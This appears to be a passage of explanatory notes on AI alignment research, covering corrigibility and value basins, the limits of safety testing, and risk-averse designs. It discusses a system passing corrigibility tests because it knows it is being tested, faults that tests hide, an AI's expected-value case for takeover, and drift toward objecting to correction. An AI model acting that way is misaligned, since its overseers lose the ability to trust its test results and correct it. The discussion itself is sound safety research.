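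*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether values might have a similar basin. One alignment researcher guessed that they might have one if a system worked out its values roughly as people do, constantly looking for mistakes in its own reasoning. The basin might then be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. Such a basin could help a prosocial system, but a system that sincerely cares about teddy bears may never regard caring about them as a mistake.

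### What designers could test first

While a deferential system is still weak, designers can test whether it obeys orders to stop. Testing whether a prosocial system would drug everyone is harder, because nobody can safely give it the power to do so. But Byrnes assumes that training a brain-like AGI will be quick and cheap, so designers could train many versions with different strengths of sympathy and give each one power over simulated people.

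Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) explains why good test results might not mean much. He imagines engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they see, but they also need a theory of waves, salt and rust to predict problems that won't appear on the lake. The storm corresponds to the conditions an AGI would face after it has run large research projects, improved its own design, and thought hard about why it acts as it does.

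Suppose a new system has 100 faults, 90 of which show up in tests, and each round of testing removes half of the visible ones left. After seven rounds, fewer than one visible fault remains on average and the test results look almost perfect, but the ten faults that tests don't reveal are still there. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but this may only teach the system to pass the test. Gillen adds that a system can easily pass a corrigibility test if it knows it is being tested.

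Deference should still help if the system reports problems as it discovers them. One of Gillen's readers pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with suspicions along the way, so an AI might have time to warn its overseers. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen but thinks many of these changes are too quick or messy to catch.

His argument has changed some minds. Harms, who had relied on the basin metaphor, now thinks it conceals how brittle the process is, because making a system slightly more corrigible might require building an almost entirely new one. Herd now says there isn't much of a basin, though he thinks a roughly human-level AGI that still believed it was aligned could be a real help.

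Gillen was writing about corrigibility, but a prosocial system would face the same difficulties. A deferential system still has a modest advantage, because its overseers can probably keep fixing visible faults for longer before it objects.

Designers could also try to make the remaining faults less dangerous. A reader of the *Notes* recommended a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make AIs strongly risk-averse. Suppose an AI values a guaranteed $500 at 0.9, control of the universe at 1 and failure at 0. It would rather take the $500 than attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of success, even if its goals are badly wrong.

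Byrnes replied that giving honest advice can be a gamble too. If people need the AI's help to stop a rogue superintelligence, the AI benefits from advising them only if they follow the advice. With these invented values, the AI prefers a takeover unless people will follow its advice more than about 56% of the time. The objection is much weaker for an AI that is rewarded for designing solar cells.

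### What differences between people can reveal

People vary in how much they sympathize with others and how much they want approval, which provides a natural experiment on the strength of both drives. Byrnes interprets sociopathy and autism as examples of this variation. If he is right, they show the direction in which behavior shifts when each drive is stronger or weaker. Ordinary personality differences also suggest that the strengths can be somewhat inexact, because people with quite different temperaments mostly manage to live together.

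However, psychopathy and autism describe people rather than measure a drive. A person may be callous because they feel little sympathy or because they have learned to look away from others' distress. Autism also involves differences in perception and habits that may have little to do with social rewards, and many autistic people care a lot about being liked.

The effects of different drives may not simply add up, either. Byrnes has a simple model of how this happens in personality. As an invented example, either sympathy or fear of disgrace might be enough to make someone behave well, but a person who lacked both could do terrible harm. A researcher who studied only people lacking one of the two might conclude that neither drive mattered much.

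Personality research also can't show what happens far outside the human range. None of its participants has ten times the normal amount of sympathy or the ability to drug a whole city, and all of them have human bodies and grew up among people of comparable power. The research can still help programmers choose a starting point for a prosocial drive and see which combinations of settings look dangerous.

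The same research would be less useful for deference. Studies of unusually loyal or obedient people might help designers who want to build deference from the wish for approval, but nobody is born with anything like Nayebi's ranked objectives or Harms's single goal.
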